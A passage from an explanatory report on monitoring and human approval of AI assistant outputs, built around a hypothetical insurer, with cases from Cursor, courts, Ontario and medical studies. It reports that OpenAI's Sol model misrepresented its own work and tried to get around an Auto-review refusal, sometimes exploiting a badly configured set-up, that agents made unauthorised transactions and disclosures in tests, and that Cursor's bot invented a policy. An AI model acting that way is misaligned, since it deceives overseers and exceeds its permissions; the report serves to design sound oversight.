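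| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after a rise to 3% | Average wait after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 errors in one week | 300 weeks | 10 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| 14 errors in one week | 30 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 1.4 weeks |
| Running total of 5 | 230 weeks | 6.3 weeks | 1.9 weeks |

The CUSUM detects a doubling of the error rate only a few days sooner on average, but it detects the change almost four weeks sooner when the rate creeps up to 3%. It also raises far fewer false alarms than lowering the limit to 14 errors. An insurer that can investigate a false alarm in an hour may still prefer the lower limit.

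Both charts need random samples. If reviewers sample flagged and unflagged answers separately, the insurer should plot the weighted rate and use the standard error for that sampling design.

### Why breakdowns bring false alarms

A manager will want separate charts for topics such as water damage, theft and roofs. Suppose the insurer divides its 400 weekly reviews equally among 20 topics. Each topic then gets only 20 answers, which puts the three-sigma limit at 11.4%, so three errors on a topic raise an alarm.

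This will happen by chance on any one topic in about 0.7% of weeks. With 20 topics, at least one chart will raise a false alarm in 13% of weeks. The charts would also usually miss real changes. If the rate on one topic doubled to 4%, its chart would raise an alarm in only about one week in 23. Splitting each topic by model version or language would make both problems worse.

When an alarm goes off for one topic, the insurer should review perhaps 200 fresh answers on that topic and estimate the error rate from those alone. The 20 answers that raised the alarm may have contained unusually many errors by chance, so including them would push the estimate up.

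### Finding out what changed

A real rise in the measured rate does not prove that the model got worse.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A worse model | Errors rise on many topics after a new version | Give both versions the same stored questions and passages |
| Different questions | The rate on each topic is steady, but difficult topics are more common | Recalculate the rate with the old mix of topics |
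| A broken document index | The right passage is missing from the retrieved ones | Search for questions whose correct passages staff already know |
| A changed grader | The rate jumps when the grader, its prompt or the rubric changes | Grade a fixed set of old answers again |
| A changed feedback button | Thumbs-downs rise but the audited rate does not | Show the old and new buttons to random groups of customers |

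Testing the automatic grader first makes sense because it is quick. The insurer can keep 300 answers with settled labels and run them through the grader every week. Human reviewers' standards can drift too, so the insurer should also put a few of these answers in their queue without identifying them as tests.

Simple arithmetic can show whether a change in the mix of questions has raised the error rate. Suppose storm questions normally make up 10% of traffic and have an error rate of 6.5%, while other questions have a rate of 1.5%. The overall rate is 0.1 × 6.5% + 0.9 × 1.5%, or 2%. After a storm, storm questions make up 40% of traffic and the overall rate rises to 3.5%, although the assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of question. Recalculating the overall rate with the old mix still gives 2%, so the change in mix explains the rise. But customers are getting more wrong answers,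 so the insurer may still want to send storm questions to staff.

The insurer can test the index, the catalogue the assistant searches for passages, with a list of 100 common questions and the policy sections that answer them. If the search found the right section for 96 questions last month and finds it for 71 now, the index is probably broken. Staff can then give the assistant the right sections directly. If its answers become correct, the model is not causing the errors.

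The insurer can test the model using the blind comparison described earlier, with both versions answering the same random questions. If the provider has withdrawn the old version, reviewers can compare the new version's answers with the old version's stored ones.

A rise sometimes has two causes. For example, a storm may bring new questions on the day the insurer updates its documents, and each test may account for only part of the rise.

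### Correcting a confirmed error

Suppose a customer reports the 60-day deadline as wrong. A claims specialist first confirms the error against the current policy and checks the log to see what the assistant received. The assistant had received last year's policy, which someone accidentally put back into the document store six weeks ago.

Staff next need to measure how far the error spread. A search of the log finds 900 answers that used the old paragraph, which staff can read in about 60 hours. The search will miss answers that gave 60 days without using that paragraph, so staff should also read a random sample of other answers about water damage.

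The insurer should restrict the assistant before the count is finished, because the error is so serious. It can replace answers about deadlines with a fixed, checked text, or pass those questions to staff. Rolling back to the previous model would not help, because the fault is in the documents. A rollback is more useful when a new model or prompt caused the problem, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025. However, it also brings back any errors the update had fixed.

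To correct the source, the insurer should mark each policy with its dates and have the assistant retrieve the one that applies. It should keep last year's policy, because a customer whose damage happened while that policy was in force may still have 60 days.

The insurer then needs to contact the customers who received the wrong deadline, starting with those who can still report within 30 days. It also has to decide whether to honour the 60 days for those who have already missed the deadline. Air Canada's experience suggests that telling them to read the policy may not be a good defence.

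An error is easier to undo before anyone has acted on it. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a chatbot that gave a customer a code for 80% off, though it had no authority to offer discounts. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, and the owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was not valid.

Finally, the insurer adds the question to its test set, in several wordings and with damage dates before and after the policy revision. It reruns the set whenever it changes the model, prompt or documents.

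### The Cursor support bot

Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, had a public failure of this kind in April 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that customers were being logged out when they switched devices. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam", a bot, saying that the logouts were expected under a new login policy, but there was no such policy.

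A user posted about it on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, and other users reported cancelling their subscriptions. CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* reports that the company replied about three hours later, when the story was already spreading. Co-founder Michael Truell wrote that there was no such policy and that customers could use Cursor on several machines.

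Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reports, quoting The Register, that the company then refunded the developer who had raised the issue and began labelling AI replies in its support email. The company also traced the logouts to a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of events) that created unwanted sessions on slow connections, and has since fixed it.

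Cursor quickly confirmed the error and corrected the public record. But neither Goldman nor the passage from The Register gives the number of customers who got the false explanation, or mentions Cursor contacting them individually. A customer who cancelled and never looked at Reddit might still believe the policy exists.

A weekly audit would probably have been too slow to catch the problem at Cursor. The better warning was a sudden group of similar questions about something no company document explained. An operator can count the questions for which its search finds nothing relevant, and send them to a person when the number jumps. That might also have revealed Cursor's login fault sooner.

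### What NIST found about monitoring practice

Many operators seem to lack a settled plan for such cases. In workshops that Rao and colleagues ran, participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do after finding an anomaly. They also asked how to set baselines and the thresholds for action.

The three workshops took place in April and May 2025. One had 33 federal staff, another had 26 outside experts, and a larger one with NIST's AI Consortium had 157 participants. The report gives a total of more than 250, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted comments from the participants and passages from the 87 papers into six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

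Hallucination rates belong mainly under functionality. The obstacles there were detecting drift (a gradual change in performance or data), the cost of tracking results over long periods, and the lack of reliable correct answers to check outputs against, since these often arrive late or never. Participants also described weak incentives to share incidents, so operators may learn little from each other's mistakes.

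The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of how common each practice is. The workshop participants were not a representative sample of operators, and the organisers worked from notes, not recordings. The literature search ended in June 2025. The report documents problems and does not test any remedy, so it does not recommend an alarm threshold.

### European monitoring duties

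The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. This category covers certain uses in areas such as employment and credit, and some AI in regulated products. Under Article 72, a provider must follow a written plan to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check whether it still complies with the Act. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. An assistant that answers questions about home insurance would probably not count as high-risk, but an AI system that sets prices for health or life insurance would.

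In July 2026 the EU adopted a law that delays many of the AI Act's rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. According to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), the requirements for the uses listed in Annex III moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is August 2, 2028.

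The monitoring duties may not have been delayed with them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Articles 72 and 73 have applied since August 2, 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in one group of regulated products. It explains that the original proposal delayed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the monitoring duties are in a later chapter. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the first of those sections, so it is hard to see how a provider could owe the monitoring duties before the definition applies.

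A provider of such a product should get legal advice now instead of assuming that it has until 2028. For now, it will have to write its plan without the Commission's guidance and voluntary template, which are not due until September 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

### Ontario's tests of medical scribes

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of these systems, and the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how it chose them. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals judged the resulting notes.

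| Problem in the notes | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Invented information, such as a referral nobody had mentioned | 9 of 20 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missing key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missing such details, or the whole issue, in both tests | 6 of 20 |

These results come from tests during procurement, not from live use. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, made the same point. The percentages are shares of vendors, not of notes. If nine vendors each produced at least one note with invented information, then 9 to 18 of the 40 notes (23% to 45%) contained some. Two recordings are too few to predict the rate in real appointments.

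The minister's point is only partly reassuring, because Supply Ontario approved all 20 vendors anyway. Accuracy counted for 4% of the score and a presence in Ontario for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still qualified. Evaluators also did not watch the vendors produce their notes. The vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor warned that they could have run the recordings several times, in which case the notes might be worse in ordinary use than in the tests.

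The audit did not measure how often the approved scribes make errors with real patients. Ontario could measure this by asking clinics to compare a random sample of notes with recordings of the appointments, where patients consent. Guidelines told doctors to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had, and the auditor recommended adding that step. According to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), the government said it had already acted on some of the audit's recommendations, and the auditor's office will check progress after two and five years.

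## Requiring a person's approval before an output takes effect

An approval gate keeps an output from taking effect until a person accepts it. The confirmation step that Ontario's auditor wanted for AI scribes comes close to this. A gate can stop an error before it reaches a customer if the approver notices it, while audits and user reports mostly find errors after a customer has read them.

### What counts as a gate

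People use the phrase "human in the loop" for several arrangements, some of which give customers little protection. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

| Arrangement | Example at the insurer | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | A claims handler must accept each payment before it goes to the bank | No money moves |
| Review after the fact | Staff read a sample of yesterday's answers | Customers keep the wrong answers |
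| Power to intervene | A supervisor watches the assistant and can switch it off | The assistant carries on |
| Disclaimer | A line under each answer asks the customer to check the policy | The customer acts on an unchecked answer |

Stanford told ChatEHR's users to verify its answers, which is close to relying on a disclaimer. That is more reasonable for physicians, who know the patient and can open the record, than for insurance customers, who usually ask the assistant because they don't want to read the policy.

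The insurer can combine these arrangements. It might require approval for large payments, sample ordinary answers for review the next day, and keep an off switch for the whole assistant.

### How a gate works in an agent

Approval gates matter most for agents, because an agent can move money or change records as well as write text. Suppose the insurer lets its assistant handle repair claims, and a customer sends in a $3,000 plumber's bill. The policy pays 80% of the cost above $500.

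1. The assistant proposes a payment of $2,000 to the customer's account. It cannot make the payment itself, because only separate payment software can do that.
2. The payment software saves the proposal and pauses the task.
3. An approver sees the exact amount and account, the plumber's bill, and the policy sections that set the 80% share and the $500 threshold.
4. The approver accepts, edits or rejects the payment. If the assistant had proposed $1,900 because it did the sum in the wrong order, the approver could change the amount to $2,000.
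5. The software makes exactly the payment the approver accepted and records who accepted it. If nobody responds within two working days, the proposal expires and no money moves.

The approver should see the payment itself, not just the assistant's description of it, because agents sometimes misreport their own work. OpenAI found that in coding tasks chosen to provoke such false reports, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

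Each approval should also cover only one version of one action. If the account number changes after the approver accepts the payment, or the insurer corrects the policy while the proposal is waiting, the software should request approval again. Edits also need checking, because an approver who corrects the amount to $2,000 may leave a promise of $1,900 in the covering letter.

Doing nothing is a safe default for most payments, but a family with a flooded house may need a hotel room tonight. For urgent requests, the insurer should pass an unanswered proposal to a second approver before it expires and tell the customer about the delay.

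The software has to enforce the approval gate, since an agent may look for a way around a refusal. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to judge certain risky commands and block the unsafe ones. Auto-review doesn't involve human approval, but it can fail in the same way. OpenAI tested how its models respond immediately after Auto-review refuses a command. At the highest reasoning setting, the model Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a badly configured set-up. Another model, Astra, never tried to get around a refusal. If the insurer's assistant can reach the bank only through the payment software, retrying does not get it past a refusal.

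### Which actions to hold

The insurer should consider how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do, how many people it would affect, and whether the insurer could undo it.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the insurer undo it? | People affected | Hold for approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the claims office's opening hours | A wasted trip | No, but the harm is small | One | No |
| State a reporting deadline | The customer may lose a claim | Yes, if it notices in time | One | When an automatic check flags the answer |
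| Pay for a repair | Someone loses money | Sometimes | One | Above a set amount |
| Cancel a policy | A home has no cover | Not after a fire | One household | Always |
| Change the standard answer about water damage | Many customers get wrong advice | Only by contacting them all | Thousands | Always |

Sometimes the insurer can make an action easier to undo, which may work better than having a person approve it. For example, it could write to customers two weeks before a cancellation takes effect. A customer who had paid would then have time to object, and would be more likely than an employee to know about the payment.

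The assistant can send part of an answer while the rest awaits approval. For example, it could tell a customer immediately that the policy covers burst pipes, and add that a member of staff will confirm the reporting deadline. It should mention that there is a deadline, because a customer who is told only that the damage is covered may put off reporting it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose an approver costs $60 an hour and takes four minutes per review, so each review costs $4. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *L* the average loss if a wrong output takes effect, and *c* the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the approver stops or corrects. Without review, the expected loss per output is *pL*. If each review costs *R*, the expected cost per output with review is

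*p*(1 − *c*)*L* + *R*.

Review is therefore worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

For the insurer's answers, *p* is 2%. If approvers catch 60% of errors, review saves money when the average loss exceeds $4 / (0.02 × 0.6), or about $333. If they catch only 20%, the threshold is $1,000. The insurer therefore needs evidence of its own approvers' catch rate, because a guess could make the threshold wrong by a factor of three.

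The probability of an error matters just as much. About a quarter of the answers flagged by the insurer's automatic check are hallucinated. With reviewers catching 60% of those, reviewing a flagged answer pays when the average loss from a hallucinated answer exceeds about $27.

*L* is the average loss over all wrong outputs of a given kind, including those that do no harm. If a wrong deadline causes one customer in ten to lose a $5,000 claim and the other nine lose nothing, *L* is $500.

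This simple version leaves out two costs. Customers have to wait for a review, and approvers sometimes reject outputs that were right. If the delay costs *D* per output, approvers wrongly reject a share *f* of sound outputs, and each wrong rejection costs *W*, review is worthwhile when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

Suppose the delay costs $1, approvers wrongly reject 3% of sound answers, and redoing each rejected answer costs $20. The right-hand side rises from $4 to about $5.59. The threshold is then about $466 with a 60% catch rate and $1,397 with a 20% catch rate.

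Approvers can reject more sound answers than hallucinated ones. Of 1,000 answers, 20 of them hallucinated, these approvers would reject about 29 sound ones. They would catch 12 of the hallucinated answers at the higher catch rate and four at the lower one.

### Many small harms and one ruinous one

Suppose a typical hallucinated answer costs the customer $20 in wasted time. The insurer's 4,000 hallucinated answers then cost customers $80,000 a month. Reviewing all 200,000 answers would cost $800,000 and, if reviewers caught 60% of the hallucinations, would save customers $48,000, so the insurer should not review them all.

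The harm is still worth reducing, and the insurer may be able to do so for less by requiring approval for changes to the document store. One approval can protect every customer whose answer depends on that document. In the earlier example, someone accidentally restored last year's policy to the store, and 900 answers relied on the old paragraph. At $20 of harm per answer, the total would be $18,000. If 2% of changes contained a mistake this costly, and a reviewer caught 60% of them, each review would save an average of $216, so even an hour's review at $60 would be worthwhile.

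The formula works less well for rare disasters. About 1,000 of the insurer's answers each month concern whether a late payment has ended a customer's cover. Suppose 20 of them wrongly tell customers that they are still insured, and one in 1,000 of those customers has a $300,000 fire before anyone notices the error. The average loss is $300 per wrong answer, just below the $333 threshold. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $4,000 a month and save an average of $3,600.

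According to the formula, the insurer should skip these reviews. Skipping them would save $400 a month on average but leave 12 more households a month uninsured without their knowing it. A $300,000 loss could ruin a family, so it is far worse than 1,000 families losing $300 each. The one-in-1,000 figure is also a guess. If the true chance were one in 850, the average loss would be about $353, enough to justify review under the formula.

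The insurer should probably require approval for all of these answers, whatever the formula gives. If approvers catch 60% of the wrong answers, eight a month would still get through. The insurer should also have software look up each customer's payment record, so the approver does not have to rely on the assistant's reading of it.

### How current agents ask for confirmation

Many agents ask the user, rather than the operator's staff, for approval. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to follow the company's rules for high-risk actions and a confirmation policy that developers can adapt for their own products. The insurer could write a policy requiring the assistant to ask for approval before it sends a letter containing a deadline.

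A confirmation policy is weaker than a gate in the payment software because it relies on the model to flag each action that needs approval. If the model fails to flag one, nobody gets a request to approve it.

OpenAI tested how much such a policy helps in simulated workplaces, where models used email, messaging, sales and project-management software. The tasks contained ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but the models could complete each one safely. The policy specified when the model should stop and get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. The table shows how often each kind of bad outcome occurred.

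| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data disclosed improperly | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

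The policy cut Sol's overall rate by more than half. It helped most with transactions, where a purchase is a clear point at which to stop and request approval. It helped much less with disclosures, possibly because data can leak as a side effect of an ordinary task, such as attaching the wrong file, and the model may not detect a reason to request approval.

For Astra, the policy made little difference overall, and the rate of improper disclosure was slightly higher with it. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these figures, so changes of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance. Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it. An operator might therefore gain more from using Astra than from adding the policy, though it can do both.

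These tests measure unintended actions, not hallucinations, which OpenAI tests separately. The tasks were also deliberately difficult, so the rates do not show how often an agent would cause trouble in ordinary office work.

A user's confirmation offers little protection against a hallucination. Suppose an insurer's AI assistant drafts a letter that wrongly gives a 60-day deadline, then prompts the customer to approve sending it. The customer can confirm that they want to send the letter, but they probably don't know the correct deadline. To catch the error, the insurer needs an approver who has the current policy and enough time to read it.

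### Invented citations in court

Lawyers had a similar approval requirement long before language models existed. In US federal courts, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for it, whoever drafted it. The best-known failure of this safeguard is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York federal court imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 over a filing that lawyers had researched with ChatGPT. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists ten invented cases and seven misrepresented ones in its entry for *Mata*.

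Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It had about 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

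The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely attributes the decline to better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered.

Some of the decline may reflect delays in finding decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the database grew by about 1,620 over roughly the same period. The other 230 or so were probably older decisions that Charlotin found late, and he may still find more from recent months.

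The total also includes many cases in which no lawyer was punished. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 in the United States, 885 came from people representing themselves, who often have nobody else to check their work. Another 587 involved a lawyer, and 116 of those led to a professional sanction. Where the database gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

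The database also cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text or how many invented citations went unnoticed. An opponent can expose an invented case fairly easily, but a lawyer's misdescription of a real case takes longer to find because someone has to read the case.

Penalties have become much heavier in some cases. In June 2026, a federal appeals court fined lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to those who had uncovered the false citations.

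Fines alone might not justify much checking. If a lawyer who costs $300 an hour spends two minutes looking up each of 20 citations, the check costs $200. If 2% of such filings contained an invented case and the lawyer caught 95% of them, the average loss from filing one would have to exceed about $10,500 for the check to pay for itself. That is more than three times the median penalty. But a bad filing can also lose the client's case, waste the court's time and end the lawyer's career, and the calculation should include those losses too.

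Some lawyers corrected the problems they noticed but left false legal claims in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false statements of law. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon found that deleting fake cases while keeping the legal claims they had supposedly supported was not a correction. An approver editing a hallucinated answer could likewise remove a bad citation but keep the 60-day deadline it was meant to support.

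Approvers also need time to check the output. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

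Courts disagree about whether to add a formal step. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. A certificate may remind lawyers to check their filings, but those who sign briefs without reading them can do the same with certificates.

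### What the English solicitors' regulator expects

In June 2026, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, expanded its guidance *Effective supervision* to cover AI. The SRA asks firms to ensure that AI-assisted work gets appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement. An authorised individual, such as a solicitor, must keep ultimate responsibility for the legal service.

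The SRA does not require a person to approve every AI output. Its passage on AI is short, and its more detailed advice concerns junior and unqualified staff, but much of that advice would suit an AI system too. Some tasks need approval before anyone acts, while routine ones need less control. Firms should consider how badly a mistake could hurt the client, how hard it would be to put right, and how much judgement the work involves. A supervisor who checks only a sample should include work the junior did not ask them to look at. The insurer reviews some unflagged answers for the same reason.

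One of the SRA's fictional case studies closely resembles the insurer's problem with the outdated policy. A firm used a template to advise buyers about a housing developer's leases. The developer changed its standard terms, but six paralegals kept using the old template because they did not understand that they also had to read the leases. Their supervising partner did not meaningfully check their advice. Nobody noticed the error for more than five years, and in the story a tribunal fined the firm £15,000. Quickly comparing each letter with the template would not have revealed the error, because the template itself was wrong.

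The regulator followed this with a formal warning in August. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) tells solicitors to be sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable. Supervisors may also be in breach if false citations reach a court without adequate review. The SRA cites the 2025 *Ayinde* judgment, in which the court warned lawyers that they remain personally responsible for their submissions whatever tools they use. The solicitor and barrister in that case were reported to their regulators.

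The numbers in Britain are small so far. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, some of them about confidentiality, according to Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law*. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed court cases by late October.

### Doctors who sign AI drafts

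Hospitals can make approval part of ordinary work by treating everything the AI writes as a draft. In Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot, an AI-written summary went into the discharge paperwork only if a physician chose to use it. If the draft went unused, the patient still got a summary written by a physician.

If Ontario adds the confirmation step its auditor recommended, doctors could still click "reviewed" without reading the notes. The click would be better evidence of a review if the screen first listed the details most likely to cause harm if wrong, such as drug names and doses, and the doctor had to confirm each one.

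A doctor who was in the room may remember what they prescribed, which gives them an advantage over the insurer's approver. Memory is less useful for events the doctor did not witness. To catch many of the omissions in the Stanford summaries, the physician had to look beyond both the draft and the notes it cited.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

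- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely.

Most of this list is about letting a person intervene rather than requiring their approval beforehand, so a provider could satisfy much of it with a system that acts immediately and lets a trained supervisor reverse its decisions.

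Article 14 requires human approval before an output is used in only one case. When a remote biometric system identifies someone, for example by their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this by law for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

These duties start on the postponed dates for high-risk systems, according to *Article 14*, an annotated copy of the law. A system that sets life insurance prices must therefore comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

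*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for placing the duty concerning automation bias mainly on providers, and for doing too little about how design and context cause that bias. For example, the provider of a pricing system could warn approvers not to trust it too much, but the insurer using it decides how many cases each approver must clear in an hour.

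## How often human approvers catch the errors

An approval gate can reliably stop wrong outputs only if four things are true:

1. The approver sees the evidence needed to judge the output.
2. The approver can recognise the error.
3. The approver has time to look for it and a reason to do so.
4. The approver has the authority to refuse.

Approvers can miss many errors even if each of these four conditions usually holds. If each held for 90% of errors, independently of the others, approvers would catch 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the errors. Researchers measure the actual catch rate by planting errors, so they know what an approver should have caught. The rates they find have often been much lower than 66%.

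### Physicians who sent flawed messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested an approval step much like the insurer's. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, they asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts each contained a serious error: a typo in a drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

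In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, some must have edited a flawed draft and left the error in. The insurer should therefore not treat an edit as proof that someone checked the facts.

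*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each. That is a point in favour of human review, since automatic checks often miss omissions.

This was a small simulation with no real patients, and clinicians may behave differently at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York City health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI drafts. People who discard most drafts will send fewer errors, but the logs do not record how carefully they read the drafts they kept.

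### Evidence that misleads the approver

Showing approvers the source of each claim probably helps them on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines and textbooks. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and the cited texts, judged whether each text supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

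In 48 cases, a physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases (92%) where they thought no citation supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 (35%) where they thought at least one did. The cited texts could be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer.

Those are very small numbers. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of the gap may come from differences between the questions. But the result fits an earlier randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and adding visual explanations did not eliminate the harm.

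Written explanations can mislead people too. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check claims with the help of a search engine or a language model's explanations. The workers relied too much on wrong explanations, and the researchers warned against using explanations in place of reading the source passages. The models in the study are long out of date, but a better model's rare mistakes may be at least as convincing.

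A citation that supports the answer can still mislead an approver if the source is out of date, as last year's policy with the 60-day deadline would be. The approval software should therefore show the policy in force on the date of the damage as well as the passage the assistant retrieved.

### Errors that trained people accept

An approver can have the knowledge to spot an error and still accept it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

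People trained to use AI can still miss its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which contained deliberate errors for one group. About 70% consulted the suggestions, and the group given the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat.

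The effect also appears outside medicine. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two thirds of the participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
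|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Those with access to it were also 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

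The participants were solving puzzles for themselves, not approving someone else's work, and the insurer's approvers would know the policies well, so the insurer can't use 20% as its own catch rate. The confidence result is still a reason not to treat approvers' stated confidence as a measure of how well they checked.

### Time, motivation and the freedom to refuse

The evidence is mixed on whether more time would solve much of this. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy with the assistant available fell from 51.9% to 38.9%, but people who consulted it followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). In a third experiment, they paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, but wrong AI answers still made them less accurate.

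Time pressure may make mistakes worse without making them more common. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated a percentage from tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong AI advice in about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure. However, their estimates were further off when they had to hurry.

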